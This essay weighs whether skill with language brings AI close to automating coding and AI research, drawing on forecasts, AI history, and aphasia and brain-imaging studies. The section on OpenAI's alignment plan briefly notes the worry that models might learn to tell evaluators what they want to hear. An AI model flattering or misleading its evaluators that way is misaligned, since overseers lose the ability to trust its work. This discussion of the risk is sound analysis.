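# Does skill with language bring AI close to automated coding and AI research?

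## The argument and the terms it uses

The gateway argument is the view that competence with language puts AI systems close to being able to do coding and AI research, and so close to improving AI itself. People who build AI systems work at computers, where they read papers, write programs, and look at and discuss results. Most of this work is done through prose or code. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, became good at prose and code before they became good at most other work. On this view, the skills they gained first happen to suit the work of building AI.

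Aschenbrenner (2024) gave a plain version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, an essay on where AI was heading. He wrote that an AI researcher reads the literature, comes up with questions, implements experiments to test them, interprets the results and starts again. None of this requires a robot, so a system that cannot do physical tasks could still do it. He added that some of the biggest advances of the past decade were simple in hindsight, such as adding a layer's input to its output. Extrapolating from existing trends, he expected AI to match the best human researchers by the end of 2027.

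The argument has four premises, and each could turn out false in its own way.

1. People do AI research mostly in text. This is false if the parts of the work that decide how fast the field moves lie elsewhere, for instance in hardware, in conversation or in know-how that nobody has written down.
2. Models became competent at language before other kinds of work. This is false if the apparent order only reflects which abilities researchers chose to test.
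3. That competence carries over to code and research. This is false if models owe their coding skill to separate training on code, or if the carry-over reaches code and stops short of deciding what to investigate.
4. Doing those tasks is enough to speed up AI progress. This is false if something that models cannot supply, such as computing power, sets the pace.

The conclusion is that AI systems with language competence are close to improving AI. Language competence means the ability to understand and produce text on any subject, fluently and to the point.

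The conclusion depends more on some premises than on others. If language had not come first, the argument would lack an explanation for why automated research might arrive early, but the conclusion could still be true. It could also be true, for a different reason, if models learned to code without learning from prose. But if chips alone set the pace of progress, a model's skill at reading and writing would not affect that pace.

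### What a language model learns

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. Developers begin with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and an enormous collection of text. At each position in that text, the model assigns some probability p to the token that comes next, and the training procedure computes a penalty of −log p. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

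A model has to learn a lot to get good at next-token prediction. To get a low penalty on the token after "the capital of Mongolia is", it must have learned the city's name, and to get one halfway through a proof, it must track to some extent where the proof is going. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* reports that models develop sophisticated capabilities simply from learning to predict the next word across diverse data.

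A program is text, and the training procedure treats a line of Python exactly as it treats a line of English. If anything, code is easier to predict, since an open bracket has to close and a variable has to keep its name. Programmers also surround their code with prose (comments, manuals, bug reports, answers on forums), so the training text contains many descriptions of a task next to a program that performs it. A model can also act through text when developers connect it to software that runs the commands it writes and returns the output as more text. People in the field call this combination an agent.

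The name "language model" is now somewhat loose because, as *Robot-Use Agents* points out, these systems also handle other kinds of input. More important for the gateway argument, next-token prediction is only the first stage of training. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) describes a later stage in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces the kind of text that led to correct ones. This works for verifiable tasks, meaning those whose results a program can check automatically, and code with tests is the standard example. Salvaggio credits this method with much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics. If he is right, a model's skill at coding comes partly from practice at coding, and its fluency in prose may explain less of that skill than the gateway argument implies.

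### One research project from start to finish

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work and sorted it into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. It is easier to judge how much of AI research happens in text by looking at a single project. For example, a researcher might suspect that an extra normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, would make training more stable.

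She begins by reading papers and her team's notes on earlier experiments, all of which are text except for the papers' charts. A colleague abandoned an attempt last year and never wrote it up, so she will learn about it only if someone mentions it in conversation, perhaps over lunch.

Then she has to decide whether the question is worth asking. The question fits in a sentence, but judging its worth requires a sense of which ideas tend to work and what else the team could do with the same month. Owen's interviewees said that this high-level planning takes relatively little dedicated time but matters a great deal to whether a project succeeds. Researchers often call this ability "taste". A more exact name is research judgement, which covers choosing problems, designing experiments and deciding what the results show.

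Next, the researcher writes the code, which is almost entirely work with text. She edits a few files, runs a small test, gets an error message, searches for the cause and tries again. This is research engineering, the part of AI research that involves writing, running and debugging code for experiments, and it takes many hours.

The researcher starts the full-size experiment with a text command, but the run itself is a physical process in which many chips draw electricity for hours or weeks. Someone had to grant her that computing time over other people's projects. Owen notes that organising a large run involves many details missing from models' training data, as well as network and hardware faults. The logs produced during the run are also text, and monitoring them is tedious.

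The researcher then has to interpret the results, which are numbers and curves. Suppose training became more stable, but the final model is slightly worse. The idea may have failed, or she may have set the learning rate badly. The screen may show everything she needs to tell which, and a fluent reader could still get it wrong. Owen's interviewees considered interpreting results, like choosing a research direction, among the hardest steps to automate.

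Finally, she writes up the work in text and argues about it with colleagues, partly in text. Some conversation between colleagues has already stopped. An employee quoted in *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account by Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, recalled that work used to depend on small favours, such as helping someone get a script running, and that people now ask the model instead.

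*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, sorts the same activities by job. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and allocate computing resources. Research engineers write the code, keep the runs going and fix bugs. The report also lists work that an AI company needs but neither job includes: raising money, hiring, and buying or renting hardware.

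So the premise that people do AI research mostly in text is roughly right about the medium, but it doesn't follow that skill with text is what the work demands. Two of these steps, choosing the question and interpreting the curves, involve little text and are difficult for other reasons. The cost of the full-size run comes from the machines.

### Recursive self-improvement

The gateway argument gets extra attention because AI research produces better AI. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people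 can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, which would make the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Some current writers define recursive self-improvement more narrowly. For example, the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026 uses the term only for a process that needs no human intervention.

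Good assumed a machine that was better than people at everything. The gateway argument requires only a machine that is good at the particular activities involved in AI research, so its supporters think the loop could start early. A loop that starts may not sustain itself, however. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would have to be about five to ten times stronger for the loop to sustain itself.

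### Moravec's paradox

Machines learned to write essays and programs before they learned to fold laundry, which fits a pattern roboticists had noticed long before. In 1988 Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old remained difficult or impossible for them. Moravec's paradox is that what people find easy, such as seeing and moving, is hard for machines, and what people find hard is easy for machines. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for natural selection to make them very good at it, whereas abstract thought is recent and people do it rather badly.

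Erdil (2024) refined this argument in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. He argued that a skill should resist automation if it is old in evolutionary terms and also mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction; age alone is not enough. Machines should do best at skills that evolution did little to optimize and for which they can train on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime. Language has both features, and in his view so does software engineering. The abstract reasoning in AI research is also new in evolutionary terms but lacks abundant good data, though he thought developers could probably close this gap by paying people to produce data and by generating it artificially. He expected plumbing and surgery, which demand dexterity, to hold out longer. His point about data is better supported than his point about evolution. As Smart Industry's *Robotics isn't having its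 ChatGPT moment just yet* explains, developers could collect text from the internet, but robots learn from demonstrations that somebody has to stage and record, which is slow and expensive.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox is a mistake. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, he argues that nobody has ever tested it. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and many are too hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. He argues that researchers ignore the first kind as dull and the second as hopeless, and that this selection creates a negative relationship between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines among the remaining tasks. He also points to computer vision, which was a standard example of a hard problem until machines became dramatically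 better at recognising objects around 2012. He denies that reasoning is easy for AI outside closed domains with fixed rules, and names law and scientific research as unsolved.

His objection to the sampling seems right, and the vision example is a reason not to treat the language-first order as a law of nature. That order describes what happened after about 2018, with text and code ahead of perception, movement and physical work. Neither point undermines the explanation from data, because it does not depend on evolution or on any claim about tasks in general. That explanation makes the language-first order unsurprising, but it also weakens the gateway argument. If prose and code both came early because the internet is full of both, their arriving together is no sign that one led to the other.

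### The weak and the strong reading

People who say that skill with language brings AI close to automating coding and research can mean two things. The weak reading is that this skill helps with the work, since a model that can follow instructions, read documentation and explain an error will be more useful to a researcher than one that cannot. The strong reading is that a model with enough of this skill can do the whole job.

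Hardly anyone disputes the weak reading, but the strong one is harder to defend. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), by roboticists at Brown University, argues that a system can write a sonnet on demand, as Turing once imagined, and still lack much of what makes up intelligence. That is a fair point about intelligence, though AI research may not require what such a system lacks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) provides a more direct test. Researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, but this split between engineering and research is what the imaginary project above would suggest.

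The weak reading can still support a large conclusion. Anthropic concedes that choosing problems and knowing which results to trust remain human strengths, but argues that progress would speed up and compound even if this never changed, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The objection is that the steps that don't speed up would limit overall progress. Linch (2026), though alarmed by how fast things are moving, notes in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI progress also depends on computing power and data, neither of which grows just because research work goes faster. A research loop without people requires the strong reading, while faster research with people still choosing the direction requires only the weak reading and the premise that faster work means faster progress.

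### Which evidence bears on which premise

The four premises need different kinds of evidence, and using one kind for all of them causes much confusion. Interviews and records of how researchers spend their time can show how much of the work involves text. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, can show the order in which AI gained its abilities, provided they cover physical and visual work as well as verbal work. High scores on coding benchmarks, however, cannot show that language competence carries over to code, because a model may have been trained on code directly. Showing this requires experiments that vary the share of prose or code in the training data, hold the rest fixed, and measure transfer, the gain on one kind of task from training on another. Studies of people who have impaired language but intact reasoning, or the reverse, offer an indirect check. Testing whether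 language competence carries over to research judgement requires open questions and expert graders, which makes such tests slow and expensive.

The hardest premise to test from outside AI companies is that all this speeds up AI progress. Formal models can work out what follows if coding becomes ten times faster and computing power does not grow, but they depend on input figures, and AI companies hold the best ones. Toner and colleagues warn that such information is often proprietary and tends to lag behind events, and that benchmarks favour clean tasks over the messy ones that make up much of real work. They also found that people who expect AI progress to explode and people who expect it to plateau can each explain away the other's evidence. When a model automates another part of the work, the first group sees momentum, while the second concludes that the part was easy.

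## Arguments from theory that reading and writing lead to research

### A machine without a body

Alan Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* contains a precursor of the gateway argument. Turing considered building a thinking machine by copying a whole man, with cameras for eyes, microphones for ears and wheels for moving around. He thought this was probably the sure way to do it, but far too slow to be practical. He proposed instead to work on a "brain" with almost no body, and listed five subjects in which it could exercise its powers: games such as chess and poker, learning languages, translating them, cryptography, and mathematics.

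Turing judged these subjects by how little contact with the outside world they required. Games and cryptography required the least, followed by translation and mathematics. He wrote that learning languages would be the most impressive because it is the most human, but he doubted it was feasible, since it seemed to depend too much on senses and movement. So he accepted half of the gateway argument, that a machine should start with work that needs no body, but rejected the other half. He was wrong to reject it, because language models have since learned languages from text alone.

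Turing did link one of his subjects, codebreaking, to science by comparing a codebreaker to a physicist. The intercepted messages correspond to the evidence, the cipher system to the laws of nature, and the day's key to a constant that somebody has to work out. The comparison leaves out that a physicist has to build equipment to get evidence, whereas a codebreaker's messages arrive without that work. AI researchers are somewhere in between, because their evidence comes out of a computer but someone has to pay for the run first.

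### Learning by reading

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to automate research before he turned to reading. In the 1970s he wrote a program called AM, which started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb, and combined them in search of interesting mathematics. It found the prime numbers, which Lenat recognised and labelled, but later stopped finding anything interesting. Its successor, Eurisko, could also revise its own rules of thumb, but it stalled too.

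Lenat concluded that his programs knew too little. Lenat (1989) explained in *When Will Machines Learn?* that most learning happens at the edge of what one already knows, so a system that knows little learns slowly. He saw two ways to get enough knowledge into a machine: give it a body and raise it like a child, or type the knowledge in.

Lenat's project Cyc, which began in 1984, took the second way. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) laid out the plan. People would first enter by hand the common knowledge that any newspaper writer assumes readers have. Once the system had enough of this knowledge, it would understand ordinary text and learn mostly by reading. After it had learned what people know, it would have to make discoveries of its own. This is close to the full gateway argument, with reading as the step that leads to research.

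The hand-built store came first because writers leave out much of what readers need to know. To understand "The ice cracked and his friends ran for a rope," a reader has to know that people can fall through ice and drown, and that a rope can pull them out. Lenat thought a program without such knowledge could not get far with text, and he blamed its absence for the slow progress in language understanding.

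He expected Cyc to grow from about half a million entries in 1989 to about 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. At roughly that point, he thought, letting Cyc learn from online texts would become more efficient than continuing to type entries in. His tongue-in-cheek answer to the question in his title was "September 1, 1994", ten years after the project began.

Cyc never reached the crossover, though over four decades it took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work and grew to some 30 million assertions. The company that ran it eventually relied on commercial work, for which it used much the same methods as its competitors. As of 2025, Cyc had shown no sign of general intelligence.

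This failure counts against entering facts by hand as a way to get a machine to read. It is little evidence about whether reading leads to research, because Cyc never got far enough to try. The approach that Lenat had ruled out worked. Lenat (1995) described language understanding and machine learning as "free-lunch tactics" that his team had avoided. Language models start with no facts and learn much of the unstated background from the text itself, since what one writer leaves out, another among millions will mention. They therefore acquired common knowledge by reading, whereas Lenat had expected a system to need that knowledge before it could read. The last step of his plan, in which a system that has read what people know goes beyond it, remained to be tested.

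### What is left to read

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how quickly a machine might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He wrote the speed as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance halves, the same effort improves the system twice as fast.

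A content overhang, as Bostrom called it, could make recalcitrance low. People have written down an enormous amount, and a machine that read with human-level comprehension at machine speed could absorb much of it quickly. Its abilities would jump without any new ideas about its design.

The obvious objection is that such a machine would probably have read most of the internet already while it was learning to read well, because developers use whatever helps as soon as it helps. The jump requires a system that can't read at all until it suddenly reads well, and the unread library can't explain that sudden change. The gain also happens only once, because recalcitrance goes back up after the machine has read the library. And the speed at which a finished system absorbs text matters less than the time people need to work out how to build the next one.

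Pretraining, the next-token prediction stage of training, largely fits this objection. Models read the internet while still learning to read, and they improved over several years of releases, so most of the public overhang is probably gone.

Some of it could remain in two places. The first is the text that models have already seen. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) discusses the hope that a more efficient learner would get far more out of the same data, but he doubts it, mainly because the relevant data does not exist for most kinds of work.

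The second is unpublished text, such as the code histories, internal discussions and experimental results that AI companies keep. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the part of *Situational Awareness* about automating research, Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to study every earlier experiment at their company as well as the whole published literature, and to develop better intuitions than any person has. He told of an intern at a leading AI company who kept suggesting experiments, and a senior researcher who said he could already predict the results. If a model could learn to make such predictions from the company's records, it would gain part of a researcher's judgement by reading.

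That would be a second content overhang, much smaller than the internet but concentrated on AI research. Its value depends on the quality of the records, which won't include failed attempts that nobody wrote up. Like the first overhang, it can be used only once.

### Handing over research piece by piece

In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu of OpenAI proposed building an AI system that would do alignment research faster and better than people can. Alignment research is the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. The three gave several reasons for using language models. The models come "preloaded" with knowledge about human values from the internet, and they don't pursue goals of their own out of the box. Many alignment research tasks can also be written as prose or code. Finally, the system could be narrower than a general intelligence,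 because it would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields.

The point about prose and code shows only that a model could receive the assignment and submit an answer without any other equipment. It doesn't show that the model could do the research, because a task that is easy to state, such as curing cancer, can be very hard to do.

OpenAI also claims that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it, and more depends on this claim. If it is true, models could produce the research and people could review it. But OpenAI warns in the same document that people will struggle to find every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper, and that models might learn to tell their evaluators what they want to hear. OpenAI's remedy was to train a model to write critical comments on its own summaries. People who read the comments found 50% more flaws on average. That is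 encouraging, but people can check a summary against the text it summarises, and they have no such text for checking a claim about how a future AI system will behave.

Research that makes AI more capable also consists largely of prose and code, so a model that can do alignment research could probably do much of this work too. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* objects that OpenAI's assistants would speed up AI progress in general, and that replying that this will happen anyway does not explain why it would be fine. This seems a fair criticism of the plan. It also accepts the gateway argument, since it assumes that a model able to help with one kind of AI research can help with the rest.

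OpenAI was describing a future system, and conceded that its existing models were not capable enough. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued in Planned Obsolescence that the automation of AI research could already be starting. Language models could write code, suggest experiments and help to find bugs. She expected researchers to hand over what they could, which would make the next generation of models a little easier to build. That generation could take on harder tasks, so researchers would hand over more, and each round would go faster than the last. She objected to the common picture in which people do all the AI research until someone builds a superintelligence, which then does all of it.

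Cotra's evidence was anecdotal. Several researchers she knew said that models made them meaningfully more productive, and one put off all coding for six hours while ChatGPT was down. The delay shows that the researcher relied on the tool, but not that they got more research done with it. Her argument doesn't need a large effect at the start, but it does need each generation of models to take over a larger share of the work than the one before.

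Cotra used to assume that a world-changing system would need to do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. By 2022 she thought that automating most of machine learning research would be enough, because the faster progress that followed would soon produce AI that could do the rest. People who hold this view care a lot about the order of automation because they expect that automating AI research early would bring everything else sooner.

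In Cotra's loop, a researcher can give a model a task and correct it in the same words she would use with a colleague. Earlier research programs such as AM did not allow this. Lenat had to write his requests as rules in a programming language, and few other people could have used the program.

### The job as software work

Aschenbrenner put less weight on models' knowledge and more on the nature of AI research as a job. He wrote that people can do it "fully virtually", and most of the advantages he listed for automated researchers are advantages of software in general. A company would train one automated researcher and copy it, instead of training each new employee separately. The copies could share what they had learned, work day and night, and eventually run at many times the speed of human thought.

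Lawfare published a reply disputing his description of the work as fairly straightforward. It draws on the computer scientist Yejin Choi, who argues that people handle new situations by using rich background knowledge of the physical and social world. AI research constantly produces situations that the training data doesn't cover, so a system that does well on familiar problems might fail at research. Lenat had the same worry, but about ordinary sentences rather than experiments.

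Aschenbrenner raised further objections himself. If AI automates 70% of the job, the remaining 30% soon limits how fast the whole job gets done, and the last 10% might be especially hard. He guessed that this would delay full automation by only a couple of years. He also passed on a question from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why, if more research effort speeds up progress so much, the tens of thousands of academics working on machine learning don't contribute more to the leading companies' progress. Aschenbrenner thought this was perhaps the most compelling form of the counterargument he had heard.

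Bradbury's question raises a problem for the strong version of the gateway argument, which holds that enough skill with language lets a model do the whole job. These academics can read every public paper and write both prose and code, but most of them lack the companies' computing power and unpublished results. A shortage of people who can read and write therefore does not seem to be holding the field back. An automated researcher inside a company would have access to both the computing power and the results, but part of its usefulness would then come from that access rather than from its skill with language.

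By early 2026 a writer could simply assume the argument. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball asked readers to grant four premises: that AI research consists of work such as optimising software, designing and testing experiments, and building interfaces to models; that much of this work reduces to software engineering; that models are reaching high levels of human competence; and that people at the leading AI companies mean it when they call automated research a near-term goal, and tell the truth when they say that AI writes much of their code. Ball thought events had largely settled whether automation would happen, and he wanted to discuss its consequences.

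None of Ball's four assumptions mentions language, and his argument depends mostly on the second. To support it, he pointed out that company executives have said for years that research and engineering are not really separate, and that OpenAI gives people in both the same job title, "Member of the Technical Staff". He then imagined a company with 1,000 technical employees, of whom 800 look for gains within existing methods and 200 look for new methods. All of them write code and run experiments. But models at the time had trouble running experiments over several days, and often failed altogether to come up with interesting hypotheses and research agendas. His second assumption therefore fits the 800 employees working within existing methods better than the 200 looking for new ones.

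Ball added that a brilliant researcher with a new idea may spend months refining it, winning over colleagues and persuading managers to grant computing time. Much of that is talk, so it is literally work with language. But he thought it much harder to automate than coding, because it involves real disagreements over strategy and who gets scarce resources.

Even if all four assumptions are true, they give little indication of how fast AI would then improve. Ball cited an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human researchers improve the efficiency of a company's AI by about 400% a year. Ball could imagine automated researchers raising that to 4,000%, 800% or only 480%.

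### Which reasons depend on language

These writers and others who agree with them give four main reasons to expect AI research to be automated early: it has produced plenty of written data, it is entirely digital, programs or people can check its results, and AI developers know the job. Most of these reasons would hold even if language models had never existed, though a reader could easily take them all as reasons why skill with language leads to research.

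The data reason does depend on language. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, teaching models to code would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Yet a large amount of text about an activity isn't enough, because for most activities people have written descriptions and advice but left no record of the steps. Reed's example is the card game Dominion. There is plenty of strategy advice online, and Claude writes compellingly about the game, but Reed thinks the training that taught it to do so is a poor way to produce a winning player. Code is different because the text online includes the programs themselves.

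Reed's distinction divides AI research into engineering and judgement. Public code contains research engineering itself. A published paper is closer to the Dominion advice, because it describes a finished project in its best light and usually leaves out the ideas its authors dropped and why. So the data reason gives good grounds to expect models that can do the engineering, but weaker grounds to expect research judgement. Reed doesn't draw this conclusion himself. He is willing to suppose that AI research will be fully automated, and disputes only that superintelligence in every other field would quickly follow.

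AI research can be done entirely on a computer, but that has nothing to do with language. Chess programs also run entirely on computers, and they beat the world's best players without using language. Working entirely on a computer explains why AI research might be automated before plumbing, but not why it would be automated before accountancy or graphic design, which people also do at a computer.

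Checkable results don't require language either, at least when a program does the checking. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicts the strongest gains on large software tasks that are easy to verify and need little new thinking. It predicts that by the end of 2026 the time horizon on such tasks will reach years or even decades, meaning that models will succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person that long. Yet it puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, up from an earlier estimate of about 15%. Together, these forecasts imply that the author thinks AI research involves a good deal besides checkable programming.

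The checks are also incomplete. Reed notes that on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic grader accepts. When people do the checking, as OpenAI proposed, the model again needs skill with language, because it has to explain its work to them.

*AI development as the first fully-automated job*, a short forum post, gives the last reason. Its author used to think that AI development would be the last job to be automated, since an AI that could do it could automate all the others. He changed his mind because current methods need a lot of data from each field, and people in other fields might stall to protect their jobs. AI developers already know their own work and accept the risk of automating it. This argument doesn't depend on whether AI development involves much reading or writing.

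Language competence therefore underlies one of the four reasons, and it also helps people give models work and follow the answers. The gateway argument gives it a larger role than this. The conclusion that AI research will be automated early could still be right, but most of the support for it would come from reasons other than language competence.

### Automation by choice

The last of these reasons suggests a simpler explanation for the whole pattern, which is that AI is good at coding and AI research because companies decided that it should be. Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, argues for this in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025). He writes that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate its own work first, because progress on AI research helps with everything that comes after. Other abilities can wait unless they bring in money.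 The industry is small and can pursue only a few priorities, so nearly all the competent agents of 2025 were coding agents.

Paleka divides the history of AI abilities into three periods. At first, developers trained each system for a particular task. From 2019 to 2023, they trained ever larger models on broad internet text, and abilities improved broadly without anyone targeting them individually. Since then, developers have gone back to training for specific abilities, using carefully sourced data and practice on verifiable tasks.

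Reed agrees that the industry has turned from general intelligence to the "targeted pursuit of coding and AI research". He cites Mechanize, which sells practice environments to AI developers and describes each one as a week's work by a single engineer to fix a single failure in a leading model. If most recent progress came this way, companies paid for coding skill one fix at a time. However, Mechanize has a commercial interest in the idea that models need many such environments, and Reed admits that he may be underestimating how widely the training carries over.

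Still, deliberate effort can't be the whole explanation. If it were, models would have been of little use for coding until companies set out to improve that skill. But the researchers Cotra described were already giving models coding tasks in early 2023, within the period that Paleka calls unintentional. The dates don't clearly separate the two explanations, however, because some companies were deliberately working on coding by then. In its 2022 plan, OpenAI named Codex, its programming model, as a foundation for future research assistants.

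The companies also had reasons for their choice. Paleka lists tasks they would want to automate first, such as turning instructions into code, looking for bugs and monitoring experiments. He thinks these tasks are attractive partly because they take up so much of researchers' time. He also points out that developers can easily generate examples and automatic rewards for them, and that researchers do them by typing, so a company can record its own staff and train a model to imitate them.

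Comparing fields helps to separate the two explanations. Developers have also worked hard on robots, but they have no stock of recorded movements comparable to the text on the internet, and progress has been slower. Law has plenty of text, but until recently few companies trained models to practise it. Reed notes that a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to doing a lawyer's job. Coding had both the text and the effort, and it advanced fastest. The comparison is rough, since the three fields differ in many other ways, but it suggests that effort produces the most progress where people have already done the work in text.

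Paleka and Reed disagree about what will happen after companies automate AI research, and events could show which of them is closer to the truth. Paleka expects companies to then automate other jobs quickly, so the change will be more abrupt for a teacher or a novelist than it was for an AI researcher. Reed expects those jobs to take much longer to automate, because nobody has recorded how people do them and companies can get that data only by putting AI to work in the wider economy.

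## Studies of people: language, thought and unwritten skill

Two groups of people offer an indirect check on the third premise of the gateway argument, that competence with language carries over to code and research. The first group consists of people who can still reason after losing their language, and the second of people who have learned to talk like experts in a science they cannot practise.

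### Reasoning after the loss of language

Aphasia is the loss of language after brain damage, most often from a stroke. In severe cases a person can barely produce or follow a sentence. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men in their fifties with severe aphasia, one of them a former university professor who knew advanced mathematics. The men heard 100 sentences such as "The man killed the lion", and for each sentence they chose between a picture of that event and one with the roles reversed. They got 49, 32 and 38 right, when guessing would have given about 50.

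Subtraction poses a similar problem, since 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers in swapped roles. The three men solved 40, 35 and 37 of 40 such problems. They also solved 67% to 81% of a set of expressions with brackets, and only seven of their mistakes came from working left to right and ignoring the brackets. Two of the men had trouble with number words, so they were probably not turning the sums into sentences in their heads.

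One of the three, known as S.A., took part at age 78 in another study, *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026). He and a 50-year-old man, G.S., saw pairs of number lists and had to find the rule that turned one list into the other. If 5, 7 becomes 7, 5, 7, for example, the rule may be to copy the last number to the front. Each rule amounts to a short computer program, so the task is a little like programming without writing code. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and they did about as well as 40 healthy people of similar age. Both men also scored well above the average for their age on a standard test of completing patterns of shapes. People with aphasia may also go on playing chess, solving sudoku and running the family's finances, according to the McGovern Institute's account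 of the study, *Separating logic and language*.

Not everyone accepts what these cases seem to show. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, a 2021 review, reports that among stroke patients in general, those who do worse on language tests also tend to do worse on problem-solving tests. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) argues that the well-known cases are a poor test of whether reasoning needs language. Those patients had lost their grammar but could still match single words to pictures, so they may have kept some inner speech. Patients who had lost words as well did badly at reasoning. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* (Duricy, Durisko and Fiez, 2025) likewise found a strong relationship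 between language and exact arithmetic.

Kean and colleagues reply that the brain's language areas lie close to areas used for other kinds of thinking, so a large stroke often damages both. One patient who reasons well without language is therefore better evidence than many patients who have lost both abilities. This seems right for grammar. Baldo's objection still has some force for words, because each of Varley's three men matched about nine in ten spoken words to the right picture. So there is good evidence that people can calculate and discover rules without grammar, and weaker evidence that they could do it without any words.

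People can also use language well when their reasoning is impaired. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024), a review of two decades of research, points to people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder that often causes intellectual disability but leaves language close to typical. Some people with brain damage also speak normally but struggle to solve problems. These cases matter more for the gateway argument than the aphasic patients do, because any proposed AI researcher would be able to read. They show that fluency doesn't guarantee good reasoning in people, and the doubt about AI is whether a system that reads and writes fluently will also reason well.

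### What the brain does with code

Functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, lets researchers look for the same separation in healthy people. They first find a person's language areas by comparing her brain activity when she reads sentences with that when she reads made-up words. These areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, respond to speech, writing and signing alike. The researchers then check whether the same areas respond when she does some other task. Fedorenko and colleagues report that the areas respond little during arithmetic, formal logic and thinking about other people's beliefs.

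Kean and colleagues scanned 29 adults. The 23 who judged logical arguments used their language areas because they had to read the arguments, but those areas were no more active for hard arguments than for easy ones. Among the 17 who worked out rules for number lists, activity in the language areas rose a little, by less than a quarter of the rise for reading sentences.

Code might have been an exception, since it resembles language more than arithmetic does. It has words and a grammar, its statements nest like clauses, and programmers write it partly for other people to read. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (2020), Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues scanned the brains of 24 people who knew Python and 19 who knew ScratchJr, a programming language for young children that uses pictures instead of text. The participants either predicted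 what a short program would do or solved an equivalent problem in English.

The language areas responded much less to code than to the English problems. They responded somewhat more to Python than to made-up words, but their response to ScratchJr was not reliably stronger than to made-up words. Most of the activity was in the multiple demand network, a set of areas on both sides of the brain that respond to many kinds of difficult task. The English words in Python don't seem to explain the language areas' small response to it, because the response was no weaker when the researchers gave the variables Japanese names, even in people who knew no Japanese.

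In *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 15 programmers, who had an average of 11 years' experience, while they read either working code or scrambled code. The areas that responded more to working code overlapped most with the areas for formal logic. Only half the programmers showed more overlap with language areas than would be expected by chance.

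The study did find one link between how the brain processes language and how it processes code. Most people process language mainly on the left side of the brain, and the more strongly a programmer did so, the more strongly they processed code on the left. Differences in one accounted for about two-thirds of the differences in the other. Liu and colleagues also mention earlier research in which people who were good at learning a second language tended to have more aptitude for programming.

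These studies were small and tested only a small part of programming. The programs were only a few lines long, and nobody in the scanner had to write or debug anything. Everyone tested could already program, whereas the premise about carry-over concerns how a system acquires the skill. Ivanova and colleagues allow that language may help people learn to program even if they don't need it afterwards, and Varley and colleagues say much the same about mathematics. A little evidence on learning comes from deaf children whose parents don't sign, some of whom go years with hardly any language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that such children can still learn mathematics and complex reasoning, though some of these abilities develop late.

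### From brains to language models

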